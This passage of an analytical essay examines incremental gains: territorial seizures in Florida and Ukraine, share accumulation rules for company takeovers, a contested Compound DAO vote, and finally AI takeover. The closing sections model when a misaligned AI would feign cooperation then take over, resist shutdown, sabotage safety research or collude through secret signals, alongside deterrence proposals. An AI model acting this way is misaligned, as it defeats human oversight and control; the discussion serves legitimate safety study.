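The American acquisition of Florida between 1809 and 1819 met all of them. In 1810, President Madison sent an agent to encourage rebellion in Spanish West Florida. Rebels seized the fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison annexed the surrounding district a month later. The United States took Mobile in 1813 without a fight. In 1818, General Andrew Jackson invaded with more than 1,000 men and captured every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine.

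Madison and his successor, Monroe, publicly blamed these incursions on rebels, pirates and a disobedient general. Spain was struggling to hold on to its American empire and couldn't risk another war. Secretary of State John Quincy Adams warned Spain's negotiator that without a quick agreement, "Spain would not have the possession of Florida to give us." Spain ceded Florida in 1819 in return for a fixed border further west and an American agreement to pay up to $5 million in claims against Spain. Six years later, Adams was already trying to persuade Mexico to move that border.

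Russia detached Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in a five-day war in 2008, and its troops later moved border fences forward at night. In 2014, soldiers in unmarked uniforms seized Crimea's parliament, airports and military bases while President Putin claimed they were local self-defence groups. American leaders ruled out a military response both times because they cared far less about the land than about avoiding a war with Russia.

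Putin probably expected sanctions over Crimea and went ahead anyway. By the end of 2015, Russia's prime minister put their cost at more than $100 billion, but Russia kept Crimea. Maass thinks Putin had expected milder sanctions, and a penalty deters an attacker only to the extent that the attacker foresees it.

Maass chose these cases because they fit the model closely. They show how the five conditions can help a challenger, but not how often states hold back when the conditions are absent. The seizure of Crimea may not have been part of a plan. Maass thinks Putin would have preferred Ukraine's pro-Russian president to stay in power, and took the peninsula only after protesters had driven the president out.

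### The full invasion of 2022

Maass's article appeared shortly before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine's interim government had told its forces in Crimea not to resist in 2014, but this time Ukraine fought, with weapons supplied by the United States and other countries. The war is still going on nearly five years later. Inkstick Media's *Beneath the State* concludes that salami tactics have hard limits and that conquests made in small steps can last longer than large ones.

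The invasion supports Maass's explanation of why slices are usually small. By threatening everything at once, Russia removed Ukraine's main reason to concede. But the invasion also shows that a challenger who gets away with small gains may not settle for them.

Russia's move from small seizures to a full-scale invasion of Ukraine can be explained in more than one way. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, argues in *Weakness is lethal* (2023) that Putin believed NATO was weak and that installing a friendly government in Kyiv would be safe and easy. If so, he may have read too much into the mild response to his earlier seizures. But the institute also argues that his other attempts to control Ukraine had failed, which suggests that he invaded because smaller steps weren't getting him what he wanted.

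*Why Russia's Initial Assault on Ukraine Was Misinterpreted* blames Western governments for misreading the events of 2014, and describes Russia militarizing Crimea and preparing for a larger war over the following years. In that account, Crimea was a positional gain. Gieczewski mentions Russia's version, in which gradual Western encroachment on Ukraine forced it to invade. ISW rejects that version, but it shows how easily each side can accuse the other of salami tactics.

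### Penalties per slice and on the running total

A defender that punishes each slice separately can rarely make the punishment large enough to deter the next one. In *Incremental Escalation as a Cost-Avoidance Instrument in International Conflicts*, the political scientist Michael Becker gives the example of a state whose rival has violated its airspace. The state could violate the rival's airspace in return, but this looks petty, and doing nothing invites more violations. By the time the violations clearly form a pattern, full-scale retaliation could make the state look like the aggressor.

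The defender can instead threaten to respond to the total loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a territory consists of fifty slices of equal value to the defender, and that a war would be as bad for it as losing ten of them. It won't fight over one slice alone, so it threatens to fight once it has lost fifteen. This threat is believable only if a war would win back earlier slices or prevent later losses. Otherwise, when the fifteenth slice is taken, the defender is again weighing a war against a single slice. The challenger can also take fourteen slices without provoking a war and then argue about whether the next one counts.

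Company law can set limits on accumulated shareholdings because shares are easy to count, but states often disagree about what has happened. *Credible Commitments* describes an imagined Soviet campaign that takes West Berlin by sending in a division to keep things calm, closing the access road and then offering supplies. Each step comes with an excuse for why it isn't an invasion. *Unobserved Offers Bargaining* adds that repeated dealings can deter aggressive claims if both sides see the same evidence of a violation. If only the defender sees it, deterrence may be impossible.

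NATO has this problem now. In *The Danger of Standing Still*, Burchell (2026) finds that Russia's campaign of sabotage and other hostile acts in Europe is becoming more frequent and more overt, and wants European governments to penalize Russia in return. In *Has Russia stopped fearing NATO?*, Leskevicius (2026) reports that drones carrying explosives enter NATO territory almost daily. He warns that Moscow may decide that NATO's threshold is "something that moves as Russia approaches it".

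Schelling suggests making the response unpredictable. If the challenger gains 1 from each slice and would lose 100 in a war, a 2 percent chance of war makes even the first slice not worth taking. But the defender must be willing to start a war over something trivial one time in fifty. If the challenger misjudged that willingness and tried to take all fifty slices, the chance of war would be 64 percent.

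An overseer that already holds a bond has an easier task, because taking the bond does it far less harm than fighting a war would. It can therefore believably threaten to take the whole bond when the total reaches a limit, if it can measure the total and prove that the agent has crossed the limit.

States can't usually arrange this, so Maass recommends making slices harder to take, with fortifications, early warning and troops near the border. In 2016, for example, NATO decided to send battalions to Poland and the Baltic states. An attacker then has to start the fight, whereas after a successful seizure the defender must start one to get the land back.

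### When conceding is the better choice

Giving way isn't always a mistake. If the defender values the whole territory at 50 and would lose 60 by going to war, it has no reason to fight even if it knows the challenger's entire plan. In Fearon's forty-year example, conceding and fighting are worth the same to the defender. Spain had good reason to give up Florida, since it could have lost much more in a war with the United States, and it at least got something in return.

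This argument depends on knowing what the whole is. The border Spain had fixed was worth little once the United States wanted to move it, by which time it was Mexico's border. A government may also fight for a territory that isn't worth fighting for because it thinks other rivals are watching.

### Slices worth having and slices that prepare a final move

Some slices would be worth taking even if the challenger never got another. American exporters used rivers that reached the sea through West Florida, so controlling that coast was useful whether or not the rest of Florida followed. Other slices are valuable mainly for a later move. China has built military bases on the largely uninhabitable Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. These bases seem useful mainly in a possible future conflict, as does Volt Typhoon's access to American power and water networks. Crimea was valuable in both ways,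 since taking it immediately secured Russia's naval base at Sevastopol and later helped Russia prepare for a larger war.

If a slice is valuable in itself, a defender can try to match the penalty to that value, as in the one-round condition. Blocking the challenger's later moves won't be enough, because the challenger will still want the slice. If the slice only prepares a final move, the defender can make it almost worthless by blocking that move, for instance by strengthening the places that the new bases threaten, without taking the slice back.

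In Fearon's river example, the first metre on the far bank is worth almost nothing as land, but it determines who gets the other half of the territory. A running total of the slices should therefore measure what they make possible, which is much harder than measuring their area.

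## Buying control of a company share by share

Shares are much easier to add up than slices of territory. A buyer can gain control of a listed company through thousands of small, legal purchases, almost none of which changes who runs it. American law requires the buyer to declare its position once it holds more than 5 percent of the shares. The British Takeover Code requires a buyer that reaches 30 percent to offer to buy everyone else's shares. Both rules apply before the buyer has used its votes, so its positional gain becomes a ledgered one, and in Britain the buyer also has to pay for it.

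### Why control is worth more than the shares

Suppose a company has 100 million shares that trade at $10 each. That price reflects what a share earns for an ordinary holder, who has no say in how the company is run. A holder with enough votes can choose the board, and through it decide what the company buys and from whom. It could make the company overpay by $100 million for supplies from another business it owns. With 31 percent of the shares, it would bear $31 million of the loss and collect the whole $100 million, so it would gain $69 million at the other shareholders' expense. (A controller may also replace bad managers and make everyone richer.)

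Small shareholders can't charge extra for control of the company, because 1,000 shares don't give anyone control and somebody else will sell if they refuse. If the sellers don't know what the buyer is doing, the buyer can gain control for little more than the price of ordinary shares.

A buyer doesn't need half the shares to control a company. Many shareholders never vote, and if the holders of 60 percent of the shares vote, 31 percent is a majority of the votes cast. The Takeover Code treats 30 percent as effective control.

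### Declaring a position at 5 percent

Under Section 13(d) of the US Securities Exchange Act, a buyer must file a form called Schedule 13D within five business days of the trade that takes it past 5 percent of a company's shares, according to guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC 2017, last updated in November 2026). The form covers who the buyer is, where its money came from, what it plans for the company and what it has traded in the past 60 days. The buyer must report any material change, such as another 1 percent of the shares, within two business days. Investors who don't seek influence can usually file a shorter form.

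The duty to file doesn't depend on the buyer's intentions. In one of the SEC's examples, a customer tells a broker to buy no more than 4.9 percent, and the broker goes over 5 percent by mistake. The customer refuses to pay for the extra shares and has the broker sell them, but must still file. Taking someone's bond for such a mistake would be harsh. Filing a form is a much smaller burden on an honest investor, so the SEC can use a rule that ignores motives.

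Until February 2024, buyers had ten days to file. *Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors* (Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues, 2013) studies how activist hedge funds used that time, based on about 2,000 of their filings from 1994 to 2007. These funds buy a minority stake and press the company to change. About 45 percent of the filings were made between the eighth and tenth day, and about 10 percent were late.

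The median fund disclosed a stake of 6.3 percent, and one in twenty disclosed more than 21 percent. Funds that waited longer to disclose didn't end up with larger stakes. Those that filed on days eight to ten had a median stake of 6.2 percent, compared with 7.4 percent for those that filed within a day. Bebchuk and colleagues infer from unusual trading volumes that the funds did most of their extra buying on the day they crossed the disclosure threshold and the day after. A shorter deadline would therefore prevent fewer purchases than one might expect.

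They had publicly criticized a law firm's proposal to cut the deadline to one day, but later data look similar to theirs. The SEC's *Supplemental data and analysis on certain economic effects of proposed amendments* (2023) reports that prominent activists in 2021 took a median of ten days to file and disclosed a median stake of 6.6 percent. The SEC's economists also found that when buyers used all ten days, the share price still rose noticeably after day five. People who sold in those last days missed that rise, so the new deadline probably does more to protect sellers than to limit what a buyer can collect.

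Faster disclosure makes activism less profitable, which is a drawback because shareholders usually gain when an activist appears. The funds in both datasets mostly wanted influence, so the figures are a weak guide to how a buyer building a 31 percent stake would behave.

Disclosure warns the company's board, which can respond with a poison pill, a plan that typically lets every other shareholder buy new shares cheaply if one holder passes a set limit. Suppose the limit is 15 percent, the buyer reaches 16 percent, and every other holder buys one new share at $5 for each share they own. The buyer's stake falls to 8.7 percent, and its value drops from $160 million to about $123 million. This dilution is the closest thing in company law to slashing. Bebchuk and colleagues cite data on 805 American companies with a pill in place, 76 percent of which had set the limit at 15 percent or less.

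### Bidding for everything at 30 percent

Under Rule 9 of the Takeover Code, a buyer whose interests in shares reach 30 percent of the votes must offer to buy all the remaining shares for cash. A holder with between 30 and 50 percent must do the same if it buys any more. The offer must at least match the highest price that the buyer, or anyone acting in concert with it, paid in the previous twelve months. The Takeover Panel's *Miscellaneous Code amendments* (2021) calls these twelve months the look-back period. If the buyer pays more while the offer is open, it must raise the offer to match. The Panel, which administers the Code, revised other parts of it in February 2026. Wedlake Bell's *Navigating the Takeover Code* notes that companies coming under the Code when they list their shares must now describe Rule 9's offer requirement to investors.

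To see what each rule costs, suppose both apply to the company with 100 million shares, and a buyer with 4 percent wants 31 percent. (A real British company has an earlier disclosure threshold, at 3 percent according to Proxymity, which sells shareholder-tracking services.) The buyer reaches 6.3 percent before it files. The filing raises the price by 6 percent, within the range of roughly 5 to 8 percent that the SEC's economists found in several studies of activist filings. As investors realize the buyer wants control, the price rises to $12.

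| Purchase | Cost of the shares | What the rules add |
|---|---|---|
| From 4% to 5% | $10 million | Nothing |
| From 5% to 6.3% | $13 million | A public filing within five business days |
| From 6.3% to 29.9%, at an average of $11.30 | $267 million | About $31 million of that cost, because the price has risen |
| From 29.9% to 31%, at $12 | $13 million | A duty to offer $828 million for the other 69 million shares |

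The buyer gets shares in return for its $828 million. If those shares are really worth $10 each, it overpays by $138 million when everyone accepts. But it then owns the whole company, so any money it diverted through an overpriced supply contract would already be its own. It would gain nothing from diverting it, whereas it gained 69 cents for every dollar it diverted when it owned 31 percent.

A mandatory bid removes much of the payoff from abusing control, and the buyer's own purchases set the bid price. The Panel therefore doesn't need to know what control is worth to the buyer, which it would need to know to set a bond.

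The price rule also stops the buyer from paying extra only to the people who can give it control. If the buyer had paid the founder $15 a share a few months earlier, it would have to offer everyone $15, which would add $207 million to the bid.

Rule 9 has some gaps. A buyer can stop at 29.9 percent and still win any vote in which turnout is below 59.8 percent. The mandatory bid also lapses if it doesn't take the buyer past 50 percent. If a buyer with 31 percent has never paid more than the market price, hardly anyone may accept its bid, and it then keeps its stake without buying anyone out. The other shareholders have at least had a chance to sell, and the buyer would normally have to make another bid if it bought more shares.

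The rule can also block a good takeover, because someone who could run the company better but can't raise $828 million has to stop below 30 percent. A holder can also pass 30 percent without buying more shares. In some companies, certain shares lose their extra votes after an event such as the founder's death, which raises everyone else's share of the votes. Mondaq's *Takeover Panel finalises rules on DCSS, IPOs and share buybacks* explains that the Panel will normally excuse an "innocent bystander" who passes 30 percent in this way.

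### Hidden partners and borrowed exposure

Six investors with 4.9 percent each hold 29.4 percent together, but none has to file individually. American law therefore combines their shares if they act as a group in buying, holding, voting or selling them. For example, the SEC says that several large shareholders who jointly hire an adviser to talk a company out of issuing new shares have formed a group and must report their combined stake. But investors who only negotiate together over the terms for buying new shares from a company do not form a group, according to an answer the SEC added in November 2026. In Britain, six partners with 5.2 percent each would have to make a bid, because Rule 9 counts the shares of everyone acting in concert.

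An understanding between investors is much harder to detect than a share purchase. *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner* (2022) looked for signs of such understandings in downloads from the SEC's website. It identified investors who repeatedly downloaded documents about one activist's targets in the days before that activist filed. Those investors, whom the filings didn't name, increased their holdings before the news lifted the price. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shining a Light on Strategically Leaked Plans of Activist Investors* (2020), trading in these targets in the ten days before disclosure was higher by about 0.5 percent of each target's shares. This is good evidence of leaks, but someone who acts on a tip hasn't necessarily agreed how to vote.

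Partners can also pool their money in a vehicle that buys shares in a single company. *SEC Issues Guidance on Disclosure Obligations for Activist Fund Structures* (Ho, Tsu and Rong, 2026) describes such vehicles as increasingly common. In July 2026, SEC staff said that an activist vehicle of this kind must name its investors if those investors knew the target in advance. Hedge funds object to naming their backers, as they do to disclosing their positions, because they say it helps copycats. Target companies say they need the names to defend themselves (Herbst-Bayliss, 2026, *US activist investors must disclose clients in filings, SEC says*).

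Derivatives let a buyer profit from shares without owning them. In a total return swap, a bank pays the buyer any gain on, say, 10 percent of a company's shares, and the buyer pays the bank interest and covers any loss. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself. A buyer who owns 4.9 percent of the company and has this swap profits from a price rise as if it owned 14.9 percent, but can't vote the bank's shares. When the swap ends, the bank will probably want to sell those shares, and the buyer is well placed to buy them.

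The SEC proposed in 2022 to count some of these cash-settled contracts as ownership, then dropped the idea in its *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023). Under its July 2026 guidance, an ordinary cash-settled swap doesn't count towards the 5 percent, but it can if the buyer uses it to tell the bank how to vote or arranges in advance to acquire the shares. According to Mayer Brown's *No-Action Letter on “Group” Reporting under Section 13(d) and 13(g)*, SEC staff accepted in January 2026 that a large bank and its clients don't become a group just by signing ordinary derivative contracts. The Takeover Code is stricter and treats a derivative that gains when the share price rises as an interest in the shares. The buyer in this example would be at 14.9 percent under the Code and 4.9 percent under the American rule.

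### The vote at Compound

Compound is a service on the Ethereum blockchain for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency. Holders of its token, COMP, vote on how to run it and how to spend its treasury. However many tokens a holder has, they don't have to disclose their stake or offer to buy out the other holders.

In July 2024, the Golden Boys, a group led by someone using the name Humpy, asked Compound to put treasury tokens into a vault the group had created. Bankless reports that the group had lost votes on two earlier versions, which asked for 92,000 COMP. Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), the voting record for a 15 July attempt, shows about 119,000 votes in favour and 579,000 against.

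The group's Proposal 289 passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636, granting the vault 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. Votes in favour had risen almost sixfold in two weeks, and critics accused the group of buying large numbers of tokens on the open market. Only 57 addresses voted, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*.

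The proposal's text on Tally describes the grant as a one-year investment that would earn income for COMP holders. The grant was also a positional gain for the group. If the group controlled all the votes in favour and could also vote the new tokens, it would have had about 1.18 million votes, nearly twice as many as its opponents had just cast. As with land in Fearon's model, each gain would have made the next one easier.

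The tokens were not due to move until 30 July, which gave the opponents time to propose that a set of community-controlled keys could be used to cancel approved transactions. Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* reports that the group then agreed to give up the grant. In return, Compound would develop a product that pays 30 percent of Compound's reserves each year to people who lock up their COMP, in proportion to the amount locked up. Compound's voters would control the product, but the group stood to receive a share of the payments as a large holder of COMP.

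A version of Rule 9 would have made the attempt much less attractive. At $48 a token, an offer for just the tokens voted against the proposal would have cost about $30 million, more than the grant was worth. The group would also have owned more of the treasury it was drawing on.

### What has to be true before anyone can charge for a position

Regulators can charge for a shareholding because they can measure it in a single unit, they know roughly when it gives the holder control, and they can trace who holds it. Derivatives make the measurement less reliable by separating votes from profits, and secret partnerships make holders harder to trace.

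At Compound, anyone could count the tokens, and under the voting rules a proposal passed if it received at least 400,000 votes in favour and more votes for than against. But someone facing a 30 percent limit could have split their tokens among a hundred anonymous addresses, so a mandatory bid rule would have worked only if Compound had also required large holders to identify themselves.

The main difficulty with access to computer systems is finding a unit to measure it in. A company can list an agent's leftover permissions, but their value depends on how they combine. The level at which access becomes control is sometimes obvious. At Drift, it was two of the five keys, and at XZ, it was roughly the right to change the code and release it. A company can set stricter rules for anyone approaching such a level, even if it can't measure the value of all the access below it. Access is easiest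 to trace when the company's own agents hold it, provided the company keeps track of them, and much harder when outsiders such as Jia Tan do.

Trust meets none of these conditions reliably. No rating would have captured the trust that Drift's contributors placed in the trading firm, even though an agent's ratings look like a unit of trust. Nobody knows in advance how much trust is enough for a theft. Unless someone verifies who is behind each name, one operator can use several names to build trust in another, as apparently happened at XZ.

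## AI takeover as the final payoff

An AI system that took control of the world would leave nobody able to punish it, whereas courts and regulators can still punish someone who buys control of a company. The AI's gain could also be far larger than any bond, and may have little to do with money.

### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines researchers testing an AI in a sandbox. It cooperates and shows good judgment, and after some adjustments the results are as good as they could be, so the researchers let it out. When it becomes strong enough, it attacks without warning and starts reshaping the world to suit its own goals. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. While AI systems are weak, smarter ones are safer, so the researchers' experience misleads them about how stronger systems will behave.

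*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, explains why an AI might cooperate until it reaches a threshold of power and then defect. A weak AI gets more by trading with people than by fighting them. It may also want to seem friendly because they could shut it down or change its goals. Both reasons to cooperate disappear once it can take what it wants and resist shutdown, even if its goals stay the same.

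The enemy adviser in Sobel's model also tells the truth until the stakes are high enough, but the client survives the lie and stops trusting the adviser. People may have no second chance after a takeover. The campaign condition implies that deterring an AI with an even chance of success would require a bond it values as much as the takeover itself. If the AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips, as in Bostrom's best-known example, the bond would have to be most of the universe.

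### When patience outweighs any fixed cost

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a formal version of the view that no finite stake is enough. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, earns a reward of 1 in every time step while it runs. Under human control, it faces a probability p of permanent shutdown at each step. It can instead take over, which always succeeds, costs C once and ends the risk of shutdown. With a discount factor of δ, the AI takes over if

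C < δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

The first term is the value of running forever after a takeover, and the second is the value of cooperating. If δ is 0.99 and p is 1 percent, these are 99 and about 50, so the AI takes over unless it would lose more than about 49 steps' reward by doing so. As δ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit but the second never exceeds 1/p, or 100, so a sufficiently patient AI will accept any fixed loss to take over.

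If takeover always succeeds, a bond is useless because the AI never loses it. Suppose a takeover succeeds 60 percent of the time, and failure means shutdown and the loss of the bond. The last column below shows the bond needed to deter takeover in that case, ignoring other losses. All amounts are in steps' worth of reward, and p is 1 percent.

| Discount factor (δ) | Value of cooperating | Highest cost worth paying for a certain takeover | Bond needed if takeover succeeds 60% of the time |
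|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 49 | 23 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 908 | 1,271 |
| 0.9999 | 99 | 9,900 | 14,751 |

A finite bond is now enough in every row, but the size needed depends heavily on the AI's patience, which nobody knows. The bond also works only if the AI cares about losing its money after it has been shut down, which it might if the money would otherwise keep serving its goals.

In this model, the threat of shutdown gives the AI its reason to attack. If p falls to 0.01 percent and δ stays at 0.99, even a takeover in which the AI loses nothing isn't worthwhile. Saklakov also finds that peace is unstable if both sides know that the AI would lose nothing by attacking, because people would then try to shut it down first. A treacherous turn therefore depends on people not knowing that the AI would lose nothing.

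The model leaves out the treacherous turn because Saklakov assumes that the AI gains nothing by waiting, so it attacks immediately or never. Suppose instead that a takeover has a 20 percent chance of success today and a 90 percent chance in 50 steps, with δ at 0.99 and p at 1 percent. Attacking today is worth about 20, cooperating forever 50, and cooperating for 50 steps before attacking 64, so the AI waits and then attacks. It would not attack today even without a bond, but deterring it at step 50 takes a bond of about 389.

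### An AI that trades because it fears punishment

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that incentives can restrain even an AI that cares nothing for people. In the simplest version of the model, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. The AI can buy or steal it. If it steals, people either accept the loss or pay to recover the zinc and punish the AI, for example by limiting its computing power or taking its bond.

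Suppose the AI gains 4 by trading, gains 10 by stealing without punishment, and loses 20 if it steals and is punished. People lose 8 from a theft. If they would lose 3 by punishing the AI, they will do it, so the AI trades. If they would lose 12, they won't, so the AI steals. A bond that people already hold reduces their loss from punishing the AI, which makes the threat more believable. Thompson assumes that people notice every theft, but with these numbers the AI would still trade if people caught at least one theft in five.

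This argument works for zinc because stealing zinc doesn't reduce people's ability to punish the AI. Thompson extends the argument to an AI that wants political power, but taking that power could leave people unable to punish the AI.

Thompson also considers an AI that is too strong to punish. If it takes everything people have, they lose their reason to produce more, so it may do better by taxing them. Suppose robbery brings it 10 this year and 1 in every later year, while taxation brings it 6 a year. It prefers taxation if its discount factor is above 4/9. A more patient AI is therefore less inclined to rob people, whereas in Saklakov's model patience makes an attack more likely.

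Thompson's AI, by contrast, needs what people produce. He argues that even a more productive AI might leave mining to people because it has better uses for its computing power. But if building mining machines took fewer resources than leaving people the land and energy they need, the AI would have little reason to keep them working. Even if the argument holds, a bond has not deterred the AI from taking over, and people live under what Thompson calls a "rational autocrat".

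People might do better if they could move to a rival AI that takes less. They could also refuse to produce more than they need to survive, so that an AI that wanted more zinc would have to pay in advance. Both options require freedoms that an AI in full control might not allow.

### Making a small payment more attractive than the universe

Another approach is to change how much the AI wants the prize. Suppose it can have 1,000,000 units of resources for certain, or attempt a takeover with a 1 percent chance of 1,000,000,000 units. If its utility is proportional to its resources, the attempt is worth 10,000,000 on average, so it attempts the takeover. If its utility is the square root of its resources, the certain amount is worth 1,000 and the attempt is worth 1 percent of 31,623, or about 316, so it takes the certain amount.

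The square-root agent is risk-averse because each extra unit matters less to it than the last, but it still gambles if its chance of success is above 3.2 percent. At even odds, it would turn down any guaranteed amount below 250 million units, a quarter of the prize.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) therefore recommends training AI systems to have much stronger risk aversion, with a utility function close to

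u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is wealth in dollars and α sets the degree of risk aversion. Utility never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes. With α = 0.01, $394 already provides 98 percent of the utility of owning the universe.

Suppose this AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over, gets nothing if it fails, and thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. A promise of $394 is then enough to make it cooperate. At 10 percent interest, that is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. An AI with linear utility would demand more than half the universe even if it fully trusted the offer, which it would have good reason to doubt.

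The promised pay works like the withheld wages in Akerlof and Katz's model, because the AI loses it by rebelling. The AI also doesn't need to own anything at the start. If s is its chance of taking over and t its chance of getting paid, the smallest sufficient payment is

−ln(1 − s/t) / α.

With s at 50 percent and t at 90 percent, the payment needed is about $81. If s is at least as large as t, no payment is enough. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that the proposal fails for an AI that is almost certain to win, but expects weaker systems to come first.

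The same approach can estimate how much compensation an AI would want for a small loss of position. Suppose a piece of safety research would reduce the AI's chance of taking over from 50 to 49 percent. The AI with linear utility would want almost 2 percent of the universe to do the work willingly, while the risk-averse one would want $1.99.

The training doesn't have to produce exactly the intended α. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the payment that deters a takeover rises from $394 to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which may be affordable for an AI that does very valuable work. But if the AI is too risk-averse, it might steal $10 when it is almost certain to get away with it, rather than work for a larger but less certain wage.

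Developers could train risk aversion by offering an AI choices between real payments, such as $4 for certain or a 50 percent chance of $10. They can easily check whether it made the intended choice, which is much harder for a goal such as following the spirit of an instruction. The main doubt is whether an AI that turns down a risky $10 would also turn down a real chance to take over the world. Early experiments found that risk aversion learned with small sums carries over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical ones. But nobody can safely test whether it carries over to a real opportunity for takeover, and an AI that already wanted to take over could fake risk aversion during training.

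Risk aversion could also make a well-meaning AI less useful. One that cared only about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do a lot of good but carried a tiny risk of disaster.

### Deals with AIs that are too weak to win

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes negotiating with schemers before any AI is strong enough to take over. A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its aims and acts strategically to achieve them. An early schemer has at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future, and its developer will soon replace it with a stronger model that may have different aims.

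Such an AI could offer to demonstrate that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, and reveal security flaws or the secret signals it uses to collude with other AIs. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had tools good enough to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

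Even an AI with linear utility might accept a deal. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of taking over, and its help would raise the chance that people stay in control from 50 to 70 percent. In return for its help, people promise it 5 percent of future resources if they stay in control. By helping, it expects 3.5 percent of the total instead of 1 percent, and people expect 66.5 percent instead of 50. It would still gain if it thought there was only an even chance that people would keep the promise. A much stronger AI might ignore the same offer because it expects to get more by force.

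The AI has good reasons to doubt any offer. Its developer controls most of what it sees and could invent the whole deal to trick it into confessing. AIs can't own property or enforce contracts, so people could refuse to pay after getting the information. A company also has no authority to promise a share of humanity's future. Smaller, immediate payments would be easier to believe, and a record of keeping earlier promises would also make offers more credible.

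People also have reasons to doubt a deal with an AI. They can check a security flaw immediately, but not whether the AI has stopped sabotaging research. An AI might agree to a deal in one conversation and break it in another. It might also claim to be misaligned when it isn't, so Redwood Research suggests paying only AIs that really were scheming and could really help. If AI capabilities improve very quickly, there may be little time between the first AI worth negotiating with and one that no longer needs a deal.

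Redwood Research compares these difficulties to the commitment problems Fearon studied in war. In his river example, both states would gain from agreeing on a border, but the stronger one would have no reason to respect it later. An early AI is easier to bargain with because it is still weak, but if it stays weak, the people who made the promise will likewise be tempted to break it.

### Can anyone measure an AI's power?

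If people could measure how close an AI was to taking over, they could raise its bond or restrict it in time. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a formal measure of power in 2021, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains and criticizes. They define an agent's power in a given state as its ability to achieve a range of possible goals from there:

Power = (1 − δ)/δ × average of (V − R).

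V is the total discounted reward the agent can get by acting as well as possible, and R is the reward for its current state. The average is over all the goals the agent might have, and the fraction at the front converts the total into a reward per step.

For example, suppose an agent is either shut down for good or in a room with two spots, where it can stay put or move at every step. Each state is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 to the agent. If it is shut down, its power is 0.5, the average value of the only state it will ever be in. In the room, it can choose the better spot, which is worth 1 unless both are worth 0, so its power is 0.75. With three spots its power would be 0.875, and with ten it would be 0.999.

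Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, states with more options give an agent at least as much power as states with fewer, and that keeping options open tends to be the best policy. Shutdown leaves only one option, so agents with most of these reward assignments would avoid it. Saklakov relies on this work to argue that almost any misaligned AI would want to remove its off switch.

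Thorstad argues that the theorems fall well short of showing that an AI would try to take over. An agent with more power in this sense is better able to achieve its goals, but its goal might be to save the whales. Avoiding shutdown is also far less extreme than disempowering humanity.

He then imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either people can solve the problem by offering AIs a Dreamland, or the number of options isn't a good guide to what an intelligent agent would do.

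Thorstad's last objection is that the theorems count every way of shuffling rewards among states, as if training were equally likely to produce any of them. It isn't just luck that a person would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Similarly, training on human writing may make some goals much more likely than others.

As evidence, he notes that a language model gave sound moral reasons for refusing to infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. But a model can know the right answer without acting on it, and a patient defector would give the same answer.

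These objections weaken the prediction that AIs will seek power, but an overseer might still want to measure the power they have. Dreamland is a problem for that measurement too. In the example above, an agent choosing among ten ways of counting sheep has a power of 0.999, so a bond based on this measure would be higher for it than for an agent with two dangerous options. The measure also hardly changes between ten options and a million, and its units are rewards for imagined goals, which can't be converted into dollars. To set a bond, people would have to know which states matter and what the AI wants.

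### Charging for near misses and warning signs

Since nobody could collect damages after a takeover, some proposals would charge AI companies for smaller incidents that happen first. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, in which an AI does limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for.

Suppose an AI does $1 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion, so a company charged for both the damage and the risk would owe about $1.001 billion. It would then have a reason to prevent such incidents even if it could never pay the $1 trillion. But if the true chance was 1 in 100,000, the company should owe only $11 million, and a court would have little evidence for choosing between the two estimates.

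The economist Robin Hanson would instead increase the damages for each warning sign involved in a harmful incident, such as an AI stealing, deceiving people or resisting its owners' control. If each sign doubled the damages, a $1 million harm with five signs would cost the company $32 million. A court could apply this rule without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but someone would still have to choose the signs and the multiplier.

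Both proposals could make companies less willing to look for incidents or report them. They would also do little to stop an AI that gives no warning signs until it is ready to take over. They would work better if clumsier systems made mistakes first, giving companies a chance to learn and a reason to be careful.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if an AI company causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the other leading AI companies should have to cover the rest. The damage could exceed what one company can pay. For comparison, he cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, based on measures such as their computing power and AI revenue. Each company would therefore have a reason to watch its rivals and share safety tools with them.

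A company might take more risks if it expected its rivals to pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. But he notes that bankrupting a company could interrupt important safety work or let less careful rivals buy its assets. His risk formula could also be inaccurate, since computing power and revenue are easier to measure than how careful a company is.

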